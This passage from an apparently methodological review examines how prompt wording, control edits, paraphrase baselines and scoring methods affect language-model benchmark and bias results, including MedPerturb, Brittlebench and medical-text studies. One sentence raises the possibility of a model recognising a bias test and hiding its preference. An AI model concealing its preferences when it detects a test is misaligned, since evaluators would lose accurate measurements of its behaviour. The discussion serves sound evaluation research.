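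Repeats and shared random draws can establish that the edit changed the output, but they cannot show whether the factor being tested or its wording caused the change, because the edit contains both.

### Random words against rude ones

*Prompt PerturbAItions* (Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied how a prompt's tone affects accuracy, and its results show why a control edit matters. The researchers appended one word to each of 900 questions from three benchmarks. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana", "giraffe") or toxic, in three grades from "silly" through "idiot" to strong profanity. An automatic toxicity rater assigned the grades. The models answered at temperature 0 and could write only one token.

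The table shows the percentage of correct answers, leaving out the polite words and the middle grade.

| Model | No added word | Random word | Mildly toxic | Highly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 64.7 | 60.3 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 45.9 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.4 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 26.0 | 19.5 | 24.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
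| Llama 3 8B | 28.7 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.9 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 30.8 |

Random words lowered accuracy more than mildly toxic words in six of the seven models. They also lowered it more than highly toxic words in every model except Gemma, where the highly toxic words did more harm by a tenth of a point. Without the random words for comparison, the last column would appear to show that abuse makes most models less accurate.

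Shimgekar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that toxic phrasing poses a risk "beyond generic lexical noise", mainly because accuracy fell from the mildest to the most toxic words in four of the seven models. This suggests that the choice of word matters, but the study's significance tests compare each type of word only with the unedited question. When toxic words are compared with random ones, the table offers little evidence that toxicity has a special effect.

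Random words aren't a perfect control either. A model might treat "giraffe" as part of the question but an insult as a remark about the question, so the random word could disrupt the answer in a way that the insult doesn't.

The size of the effect also depends on the one-token limit. Under that limit, 24 of the 35 comparisons with the unedited question were significant at the 5 percent level, without correction for multiple tests. When the models could answer freely, only 4 of the 35 were significant, and GPT-5-nano's score fell from 76.2 to 74.6 percent with a random word. All seven models still scored lower with random words than with mildly toxic ones, though mostly by small margins.

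### Neutral details as a control

A change to some other personal detail is a closer match for a change of race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank sets of four candidates, with ties allowed. In one condition, the four applications differed only in names that signalled different races, and the models tied the candidates every time.

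In the control, the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and the models also tied them every time. The models tie otherwise identical applications whichever detail varies, so the ties carry no information about race. The control therefore rules out reading the ties as fairness, or as a model recognising a bias test and hiding its preference.

To get a usable comparison, the researchers gave the candidates applications of different quality and balanced race across quality levels and list positions. As a control, they took names from a single demographic group and divided them into pretend groups. Any difference between the pretend groups shows how large a disparity the design produces by chance.

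The same control exposed a fault in another of Vohra and Ravikiran's measures, a multiple-choice question about the purpose of these disguised tests. The models labelled 70 percent of the disguised tests as fairness tests, but they gave the same label to 74 percent of the controls, which contained no demographic contrast. Without the controls, the 70 percent would have suggested that the disguise had failed. The answer options had apparently suggested the label, since the models mentioned fairness or bias in only 2 percent of cases when they described the purpose in their own words.

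An edit that adds a detail should be compared with one that adds a neutral detail. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 479,066 test items by adding personal attributes to existing fairness benchmarks, for example by changing "female employee" to "older female employee". This edit adds an age, but it also adds a word and shifts the rest of the sentence back. Adding a neutral adjective in the same place, as in "standing female employee", would make the same two changes without mentioning age.

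### Paraphrases of the same size

Most factors have no such neutral equivalent. It is hard to say, for example, what one would be for an anxious tone. Yang and colleagues therefore use paraphrases as the baseline, since any prompt can be reworded, and liken them to the placebo in a drug trial. Each paraphrase changes about the same share of tokens as the targeted edit to the same text.

They checked whether this matching was necessary by paraphrasing 100 medical cases at five levels, from 5 to 60 percent of tokens, and asking Llama 3.1 8B yes-or-no questions about each patient. From the lowest level to the highest, the flip rate rose from 6 to 14 percent on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5 to 13 percent on whether the patient should come to a clinic. There was no trend on whether the patient needed a resource such as a lab test or a referral, because the model almost always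 said "yes".

If a researcher compared a one-word gender swap with paraphrases that changed 40 percent of the text, even a real gender effect could look small. Comparing a long rewrite with a one-word paraphrase could make the rewrite's effect look larger than it is.

For every case, Yang and colleagues compute two divergences, one between the outputs for the baseline prompt p and the targeted edit p′, and one between those for p and the paraphrase p″. They then take the difference:

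Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″).

If the average Δ across all cases is significantly above zero, the targeted edit changes the output more than rewording does. For example, suppose a gender swap produces divergences of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04 on three cases, and the paraphrases produce 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. The average Δ for these invented numbers is about 0.007. For measures that give one value for the whole dataset, such as the flip rate, a bootstrap resamples the cases, keeping each case's targeted edit and paraphrase together.

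### MedPerturb, with and without a control

The 100 cases come from *The MedPerturb Dataset*, which tests whether non-clinical details change the decisions of models and clinicians in the same way. Llama 3 8B edited each case in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") or adding colourful language ("wow", "really"). A second set of 100 cases appeared in three forms: the original, a conversation between two AI agents playing doctor and patient, and a summary of that conversation. Four models and 36 medical students answered the three yes-or-no questions.

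The study claims that models recommended managing at home about 37 percent less often than clinicians did, on average. It also claims that the models were more sensitive than the clinicians to gender and style, but less sensitive to AI-written conversations and summaries. After reading summaries, the clinicians recommended managing at home over 30 percent more often, while the models' recommendations barely changed.

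The first claim compares answers to the same texts, so it needs no control edit. The third raises a practical concern about AI summaries, but the authors note that the conversations and summaries may have lost clinical information. If so, the clinicians were right to change their answers.

The second claim is the weakest, partly because the study measured stability with mutual information (MI), which is low whenever answers are one-sided, however stable they are. The models almost never said "yes" to managing at home and almost always said "yes" to extra resources. If clinicians said "yes" to half the cases and changed a fifth of their answers, equally in both directions, their MI would be 0.19 nats. A model that said "yes" to 99 of 100 cases and never changed an answer would have less than a third of that MI, so it would appear less stable than the clinicians.

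Yang and colleagues compared the effects of edits with those of paraphrases in two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They ran 120 tests, covering every combination of four edits, three questions, five measures and the two models. Only five were significant after correction, all for colourful language in the smaller model. No test of gender was significant.

These five results amount to fewer than five separate findings, because they come from only two of the three questions and four of them use JSD or Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which measure the same shift in probabilities. The colourful edits also had a small advantage over their controls, because many of them rewrote so much text that no paraphrase could change as much. Half of the paraphrases reached at least 97 percent of their target, though, so this mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

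The choice of control makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with the fixed sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of each case. The table shows how many percentage points higher the flip rate was for the targeted edit than for each control on the question of managing at home.

| Edit | Model | Compared with added sentence | Compared with matched paraphrase |
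|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap | 8B | 2 | 0 |
| Gender swap | 70B | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | 8B | 12 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | 70B | 8 | 0 |
| Colourful language | 8B | 26 | 17 |
| Colourful language | 70B | 10 | 2 |

Uncertain language appears to have a clear effect when the control is one added sentence, but no effect when the control is a paraphrase. The uncertain-language edit typically changed over half of the tokens, far more than the added sentence did. Gender swaps changed so little text that the choice of control hardly matters for them.

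In a further test, Yang and colleagues used only sampling noise as the reference. They drew ten answers to every prompt at temperature 0.7 and shuffled them between the baseline prompt and the variant to see how large a difference chance would produce. The effect of the edit exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. These included uncertain and colourful language on every question in both models, and gender swaps on two questions in the larger model. Twelve of the 14 effects were not significant on any measure when the control was a paraphrase.

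A study that controlled only for sampling noise would therefore have reported 14 effects instead of two. But the two tests differ in other ways. The noise test uses sampled answers and detects any difference between two prompts. The paraphrase test uses exact probabilities for JSD and KL and a majority vote over three answers for the other measures, and it requires one difference to be larger than another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't say how many of the 12 other effects disappeared because of the control itself.

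The noise test also detects effects more easily in models whose answers vary less when a prompt is repeated. On the question of managing at home, gender swaps caused nearly the same divergence in both models (about 0.02). The divergence was significant only in the larger model, because its answers to a repeated prompt varied less than half as much as the smaller model's.

### Can the test find a real effect?

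A test that almost never finds an effect may be too strict. Yang and colleagues checked for this with a positive control, an edit that should change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender again, this time asking "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed 87 percent of its answers and the larger one 96 percent, and the effect was significant on all five measures for both.

The negative control was to make the patient one year older and ask the same question about gender. In the smaller model, only one of the five measures, KL, showed a significant effect, and only barely (p = 0.046), which isn't surprising with five uncorrected tests. The larger model showed no significant effect.

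The positive control shows that the test works when an edit reverses nearly every answer. To study weaker effects, Yang and colleagues ran a simulation in which they took the models' real log-odds for the medical questions and added random noise to represent rewording. They then added extra noise of a known size to the "targeted" version and counted how often each measure detected it. JSD and KL reliably detected moderate effects, while the detection rates for flip rate, MI and the phi coefficient mostly stayed near the 5 percent expected by chance. With no real effect, the tests gave a false positive 4.3 percent of the time on average.

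The simulation assumes that a targeted edit and its paraphrase add the same amount of noise from rewording, which a researcher can't verify. If replacing "he" with "she" adds less of this noise than replacing one adverb with another, comparing against the paraphrase can hide a real effect. The simulated effects were also random in direction, while a biased model would tend to shift its answers one way.

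The test in which Qwen3 models told professors from nurses measured a real bias, using 4,472 biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. For Qwen3-32B, swapping the gender raised the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points more than matched paraphrases did, and JSD by about 0.005 more, but both differences were highly significant. The regression estimated that a swap to female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which was also highly significant, and the estimate for Qwen3-8B was similar.

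With enough data, the method can therefore detect a small, consistent bias. On a separate set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate no longer showed a significant effect in the smaller model (p = 0.09), but JSD, KL and the regression still did.

### Direction and the DiscrimEval result

Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. In 70 scenarios, they compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 profiles that each differed from him in one attribute. In Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, enough to move a probability from 50 to 73 percent. But none of the 14 differences was statistically significant in either Llama model when compared with the effects of matched paraphrases.

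This result needs careful reading because the tests did not account for the direction of the changes. In an invented example, changing the race raises the log-odds by 0.5 in all 70 scenarios, while paraphrasing raises them by 0.5 in half of the scenarios and lowers them by 0.5 in the other half. Both edits cause roughly the same divergence, so the tests would not distinguish the race edit from the paraphrases. But only the race edit changes the average log-odds, raising them by 0.5, and most people would call such a consistent shift bias.

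Yang and colleagues explain that their regression doesn't apply as directly here, because each contrast compares one profile with a fixed reference instead of swapping an attribute in both directions. As a simpler check, they could have used the log-odds they had for every paraphrase to test whether the average shift under paraphrasing was also close to 1.00, but they don't report this. The finding that 0 of 14 contrasts survived therefore shows that the demographic edits didn't disturb the model more than rewording did, but not that the model treated the groups alike. They also note that the original audit tested Claude 2.0, so their result doesn't contradict it.

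Their replication of Q-Pain, a test of racial bias in decisions about pain treatment, does measure the direction of the effect. With the older model GPT-2 Large, 5 of 28 comparisons between demographic groups were significant, and in 4 of those 5 a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. Two significant effects can still differ in size, so this alone doesn't show that paraphrasing accounts for the racial differences. The regression is more informative. Changing a white patient to an Asian one shifted the log-odds toward denying treatment by −0.087 relative to an added sentence (p < 0.001), but by only −0.004 relative to a matched paraphrase (p = 0.43).

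### What a null result leaves open

Paraphrases can change the meaning of a medical case, which would make the test too strict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. In one of their examples, a patient whose arms hurt after sneezing asks, "Should I be worried?!" A long paraphrase, made to match a colourful rewrite, adds "or consider this urgent". The model has to decide whether the patient should come to a clinic, and the added words could reasonably affect that decision. On the question of clinic visits, paraphrases matched to uncertain language changed the larger model's answer in 10 percent more of the cases than the uncertain language did.

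This objection is weaker for gender. The paraphrases matched to gender edits usually changed only a few tokens, and nearly all met their target. The choice of word still matters, because replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the same patient's message slightly changes the description of a symptom. A stricter control would leave descriptions of symptoms unchanged and change only words with no medical content.

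The small samples are a more serious problem for the medical results. The gender bias in Bias in Bios gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵ for JSD with 4,472 biographies. With only 100 biographies and the same effect and spread, the p-value would typically have been about 0.12, well above the corrected threshold of 0.004. The MedPerturb re-analysis could therefore have missed a gender bias of that size.

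To claim that an effect is absent or negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out an effect that large. Vohra and Ravikiran did this after none of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant. An earlier study of charitable aid had found a disparity of 0.067 places in a ranking, so they used that as the limit. With additional data for hiring, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 places. They could rule out only penalties above 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a disparity as large as the published one could still exist in those two areas.

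They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller one ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not be reliably distinguished from zero. This is a more demanding positive control than a question about the patient's gender, because it includes effects about as small as those in dispute.

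Control comparisons can also go wrong. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, the ratings for Black names appeared to fall by 0.32 points relative to the others. This happened because the groups had received different applications in that part of the study. When the researchers compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

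## How much do current models' scores depend on wording?

A test for gender bias needs to subtract the effect of rewording, but the size of that effect matters to anyone who relies on a benchmark score, because someone chose the wording of each question more or less arbitrarily. Romanou and colleagues built Brittlebench to measure this effect in recent models.

They used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and six open models, with 15 kinds of edit in four groups:

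- Word-level edits add typing errors, drop minor words, merge or split words, or insert extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the text.
- Added context is a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrases, written by GPT-4o, change the vocabulary, change the syntax or follow no rule.

The table, from the October 2026 revision of the paper, shows each model's accuracy on the original questions and how many percentage points it lost to the most harmful edit in each group. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

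| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
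| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Every model lost between 6 and 10 points to the worst word-level edit. Paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5, and all three kinds of paraphrase raised the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the model that wrote the paraphrases may have made the questions easier.

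Among the word-level edits, typing errors lowered scores the most for GPT-5 and for five of the six open models. GPT-5 lost 9.32 points, but Brittlebench's default rate of typing errors is very high, so this loss applies to much messier text than most people type. Claude lost 4.28 points from typing errors, and its largest drop came from runs of up to ten spaces inserted at random.

Ten of the 15 edits lowered GPT-5's score by between 3.5 and 5.7 points, although they have little in common. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered Claude's score by 0.2 points and GPT-5's by 3.7, nearly as much as adding a persona did. GPT-5 may be sensitive to almost any change except padding, or something besides the wording may have differed between the baseline run and some of the others. One run per prompt is not enough to tell which. GPT-5's loss also varied across benchmarks. When the researchers resampled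 the six benchmarks, the 95 percent interval for its paraphrase loss ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

### The largest drop

The revised paper reports a largest loss of about 21 percent, up from 12 percent in the first version. This loss occurred when quotation marks surrounded the text given to Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell by 21.61 points, from 43.5 to 21.9 percent, or half its score.

Part of this loss probably occurred because the scoring program failed to read the model's answers. When the prompt also contained worked examples, the same edit lowered accuracy from 33.1 to 10.7 percent, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. A model could hardly score that far below chance by choosing wrong options, so many of its replies must have contained no answer that the program recognised. The revised prompt lets the model reason freely but requires it to put its chosen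 letter inside a special tag, and the program ignores everything outside the tag.

The first version scored the open models by comparing the probabilities they gave to the answer options, which always produces an answer. With that scoring, the three kinds of padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 9.5 points in the revision. The prompts also differed between the versions, so the change in scoring may not explain the whole difference.

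### The worst edit and the typical one

The table's figures also look large because each is for the most harmful of several edits. The average loss across all six word-level edits was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. Padding raised Claude's score slightly on average, though the worst kind of padding lowered it by 1.87 points.

Picking the worst result exaggerates the harm an edit does, even when all the edits are equally harmful. Suppose six edits each lower a model's score by 3 points, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The largest of the six measured losses will average about 5.5 points. Retesting that edit would most likely show a loss near 3 points.

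Which summary of the scores to report depends on how it will be used. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that a model's developers may want to know how stable its performance is across wordings, while someone building a product for one task can choose the wording that works best. The lowest score matters most to a user who can't tell which wording will fail.

### What share of the variance comes from wording

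Changes in opposite directions offset each other in an average loss, so Romanou and colleagues also measure how often each item switches between right and wrong. They score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then split the variance of these scores into a part due to item difficulty and a part due to wording. Here is a small example with two items and four wordings.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Share right | Variance within item |
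|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Item B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Six of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The wording part is the average variance within an item, (0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.125. The difficulty part is the variance between the items' shares, 1.00 and 0.50, which is 0.0625. The two parts add up to the total:

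0.1875 = 0.0625 + 0.125.

Wording therefore accounts for two thirds of the variance (0.125/0.1875). Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. The score was about half for most of the open models, large and small, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

Doubling the wording part makes it easier to interpret, because the result is the chance that two wordings drawn at random (possibly the same one twice) give different verdicts on an item. That chance is 25 percent in the example and about 19 percent for a model that is right 75 percent of the time and has a brittleness score of one half.

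Wording can account for a high share of the variance even when few answers change. Suppose a model answers 99 of 100 items correctly under all four wordings and the remaining item correctly under two. Its accuracy is 99.5 percent and only one item ever changes, but wording accounts for about half of the total variance (0.0025 of about 0.005).

The share also includes sampling noise. A model might get item C right half the time whatever the wording. One run under each of four wordings will often give two right answers and two wrong ones, like item B. Ten runs of each wording would distinguish the two items, because item C would be right about five times in ten under every wording. The researchers note that with a single run, the brittleness score is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

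If a model doesn't know the answer and makes a new guess for each wording, almost all the variance also falls within items. This may help explain why wording accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, and less on the other four benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have already mastered the content of these two tests, so the models now differ mainly in robustness. For a test as hard as GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation.

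The score also depends on the edits chosen, because harsher edits would raise it for any model. It is therefore useful for comparing models tested on the same 15 edits, but it is not a fixed property of a model.

### Rankings and combined edits

Applying a single edit to one benchmark changed the order of the six open models 63 percent of the time, though the change was usually small. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, and with six models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers it to 0.94. The average correlation with the original ranking was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.82 for typing errors. Quotation marks and line breaks around the text changed the ranking most, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

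Some of the models started with similar scores; the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models were less than two points apart. A small change in score is enough to reverse the ranking of two such models, as in the synonym tests by Kostić and colleagues.

Romanou and colleagues also increased the number of edits per prompt for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as typing errors accumulated. Added spaces and line breaks had small, irregular effects, while quotation marks caused sharper drops when there were many of them.

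Some pairs of different edits to MMLU questions lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy by as much as 45 percent, far more than either edit alone. The second edit rarely undid the harm of the first. The order of the edits also mattered, because reversing it can produce a different text, as in Tran's "HelloWorld" example.

### Reasoning and repair

A model that works through a question step by step might notice and correct a damaged word. Romanou and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and three of the most harmful word-level edits. Reasoning raised accuracy on the original questions from 92.0 to 93.0 percent and reduced the loss caused by the edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points, a very small but statistically significant improvement. The edits also slightly lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5.

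The baseline of 92 percent is much higher than the 78.6 percent in Claude's main results. This analysis left out every question where a program could not extract an answer, and it appears to pool the questions, which gives large benchmarks more weight. In the main results, the same three edits lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points. Some of that larger drop may again come from replies the program could not read.

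Zhu and colleagues found the opposite effect in GPT-5.4, whose extended reasoning mode increased the loss from keyboard errors. The Claude analysis covered 83,870 questions, far more than their test, so its result is more precise. But the two studies used different models, tasks and forms of reasoning, so both results may be correct.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to repair noisy prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 items each from BoolQ and GSM8K. A spell-checker recovered some of the accuracy lost to keyboard errors, but it lowered accuracy further when letters had been swapped, because it replaced some damaged words with the wrong ones. Telling the model to expect noise made the results worse in all four conditions, whereas in tests by Zhuo and colleagues such an instruction helped a larger model ignore invisible characters. Many of the differences for Llama amount to only a few items.

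The difference was much larger when the model first rewrote the noisy BoolQ prompts itself, with accuracy falling from 73 to 13 percent. The researchers attribute this to the model changing passages that the questions depended on. That can't fully explain the drop, because guessing without a passage would still get about half of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions right. The rewritten prompts probably also led to replies that weren't a clear yes or no.

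### Correct answers marked as wrong

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers.

One common scoring method checks for an exact string. If the answer key for the clinic problem contains "120", a reply of "one hundred and twenty patients" counts as wrong. A model may reply "120" when the prompt asks for "a number" and spell the number out when it asks for "a sentence", so its score can change even though both answers are correct.

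Likelihood scoring, the other common method, compares how probable each option's label is as the model's next token. If the model would begin its reply with "The answer is B", the letters A to D are all very improbable as a first token, and their ranking may not match the answer the model would have written. Rewording the instruction or labelling the options with numbers can change the ranking without changing the written answer.

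Hua and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates, which varied the instruction and the answer format but not the questions. They scored the answers with the usual methods where these existed, then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and used it to classify whether the two answers meant the same thing.

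The judge removed most of the variation in average accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma 2 scored between 25 and 90 percent under likelihood scoring, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with 12 templates and so small a standard deviation. It was probably 1.7.)

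Rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average Spearman correlation between rankings under different templates, with the same models scored both ways.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Usual scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

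MATH is the exception because its scoring program simplifies mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. A program can therefore be as stable as a model judge if it recognises different forms of the same answer.

The paper also reports judge correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for the first three benchmarks, but those correlations include the three commercial models. The commercial models scored well above the open ones on ARC-Challenge, which makes the full ranking easier to reproduce. Among the four open models alone, the ranking on GPQA still depended heavily on the template.

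The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was also one of the models tested, and a judge that accepts too many answers could make scores look more stable than they are. A second judge, GPT-4o mini, gave almost the same scores on ARC-Challenge. People then marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, and their verdicts closely matched Gemini's.

### How far the two studies conflict

Hua and colleagues conclude from the human marking that templates have minimal impact on whether an answer is correct. Their data support this more strongly for average scores than for single answers. At least one template changed whether the answer was marked correct on 27 percent of the questions, and on 48 percent of those in GPQA. Changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the averages.

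Their results can be converted to the measure used in Brittlebench. They report Fleiss' kappa, an agreement statistic for more than two annotators, with the 12 templates in the role of annotators. For 12 wordings, the share of variance within items is

share = (1 − κ) × 11/12.

Kappa ranged from 0.67 on GPQA to 0.79 on MATH and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which gives shares of 30 to 19 percent. So wording still affects individual answers even with better scoring. These shares are well below the half that Romanou and colleagues found for most open models, but their 15 edits included heavy noise, while Hua and colleagues tested only reworded templates.

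The two studies' results on paraphrases are largely similar. Brittlebench's three kinds of paraphrase lowered the score of every model except GPT-5 by about one point or less. The studies differ most on results that may reflect failures in scoring, such as the collapse in Llama 3.1 8B's score when the prompt was put in quotation marks.

In Romanou and colleagues' Brittlebench tests of free-form answers, Llama 3.3 70B solved 53.8 percent of the original GSM8K problems and 65.6 percent with added context. The same model solved 95 percent of GSM8K problems in a small test by Zhu and colleagues. Brittlebench's lower baseline suggests that its scoring missed many correct answers. If so, the added context may have improved the format of the replies more than the arithmetic.

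On HumanEval, where a model has to complete a short program, word-level edits lowered the same model's score from 47.6 to 1.8 percent. The model copied split words such as "numbe r" from the prompt into its code, so the code could not run. A programmer would have repaired the names, so the model did fail, but not at working out what the program should do.

Neither study ran the direct test, which would have a judge mark the replies to Brittlebench's noisy questions. Other evidence suggests that typing errors would still cause a loss. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that turns questions about clinical trials into database queries. Putting questions in lower case, using abbreviations or replacing generic drug names with brand names changed exact-match accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 points,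 while typing errors in a clinical term lowered it by 5.9 points. A score based on running the queries, which doesn't depend only on the form of the answer, changed by similar amounts.

### Noise in other recent tests

Several other studies from 2026 also found that typing errors are among the most harmful small edits, though the size of the loss varies greatly. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text. Keyboard errors at the highest setting lowered their scores by 0.89 to 4.02 points, more than any other edit at that setting. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their Brier scores, which measure how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answers, did not always worsen by less than those of smaller models.

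*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on recognising what a user wants from a short request. Typing errors lowered scores the most, swapping neighbouring words lowered them by an average of 2.2 points, and putting the text in lower case did no harm. Qwen2 7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, but typing errors lowered its score almost nine times as much as they lowered Qwen2.5 7B's. A model's score on clean text is therefore a poor guide to its robustness, although the test used only 500 requests and one random set of errors.

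Sensitivity to wording also depends on the task. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy on MMLU fell consistently as the rate of typing errors rose. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, Phi-4 lost 9.79 percent while two smaller models gained slightly.

Most of these results are for models that newer ones have replaced. The most recent commercial model among them is GPT-5.4, which Zhu and colleagues tested. There seem to be no comparable results for models released since mid-2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models' scores drop as much when the wording changes.

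### Medical texts

Many people type medical questions while ill or in a hurry, and one estimate is that 14 percent of health-related searches contain a typing error. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) cites this figure and tests a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical text classifier. All three labelled the sentiment of short posts and sorted medical abstracts by disease, but only the GPT and Llama models answered questions about clinical notes. A program misspelt words, replaced them with words that sound similar ("disease" with "decease") or removed them, at three rates each.

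The study's main finding is that performance was stable or improved in 151 of 270 cases, where "stable" means that a score fell by less than 5 percent of its original value. By that standard, Claude's score in Brittlebench would also count as stable, since word-level edits lowered it by an average of 3.2 points from 78.6. The two studies appear to contradict each other, one reporting robustness and the other brittleness, partly because they use different labels.

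The 270 cases also overstate the amount of evidence. They come from 72 combinations of model, task, edit and rate, and each combination is counted three or four times because Joshi used several measures of performance. When each combination is counted once, 40 of the 72 were stable or better, about the same proportion as in the 270 cases, but only 5 improved (7 percent instead of 14).

The four most severe losses in this smaller count all followed the removal of words. This can delete information that a question depends on, so the model may have had no way to answer correctly. Misspelt and sound-alike words did not cut any score by more than half.

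Some of the improvements are doubtful too. One abstract about gallbladder cancer was officially labelled "digestive system disease", but the model chose "neoplasm", a term for tumours that includes cancer. After the program corrupted words such as "carcinoma", the model switched to the official label, and its score improved because the text no longer clearly mentioned cancer.

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reaches the much more alarming conclusion that minor changes in phrasing make medical models unreliable and can lead to harmful advice. The evidence is weak because the study used 100 questions per condition and older models, including GPT-3.5 and two text-analysis models, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, that were not designed to write answers.

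Its main results measure how similar the replies are to reference texts, how many replies are valid and how many follow the instructions, but not how many are correct. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid replies fell from 99.2 percent to 96.1 percent after vocabulary changes and to 94.2 percent after syntax changes. The conclusion describes declines of this size as a loss of accuracy, but a valid reply can still contain the wrong diagnosis. Some replacements also changed the meaning. For example, "stethoscope" replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body.

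Patients also use everyday words for medical terms, which changes more of the text than a typing error does. Zhao and Yang (2026) rewrote health questions this way in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* and warned that models may misinterpret clinically relevant details. A lay description can be less precise than the medical term, so researchers have to check that the rewritten question keeps the detail the correct answer depends on.

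## What do these edits show in tests of honesty, safety and bias?

A benchmark like MMLU has an answer key, so an edit that turns right answers into wrong ones lowers the model's accuracy. Many tests of honesty, safety and bias have no such key because they measure a tendency, such as how often a model lies, tries to persuade the user, or tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

Sampling noise makes a model's tendency hard to measure from a few answers. If a model lies half the time, a lie rate measured from four runs has a standard error of 25 percentage points, and even with 20 runs the standard error is 11 points.

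Programs can't reliably recognise a lie or flattery, so another model usually scores the answers. If this judge also sees the edited prompt, the edit may affect its verdict as well as the answer. A researcher can check for this by having the judge score the same answer twice, once with the baseline prompt and once with the variant.

Scores near 0 or 1 cause a different problem because they can move far in only one direction. If a model is never sycophantic on the baseline prompt, any edit that changes its sycophancy score will make the model look worse.

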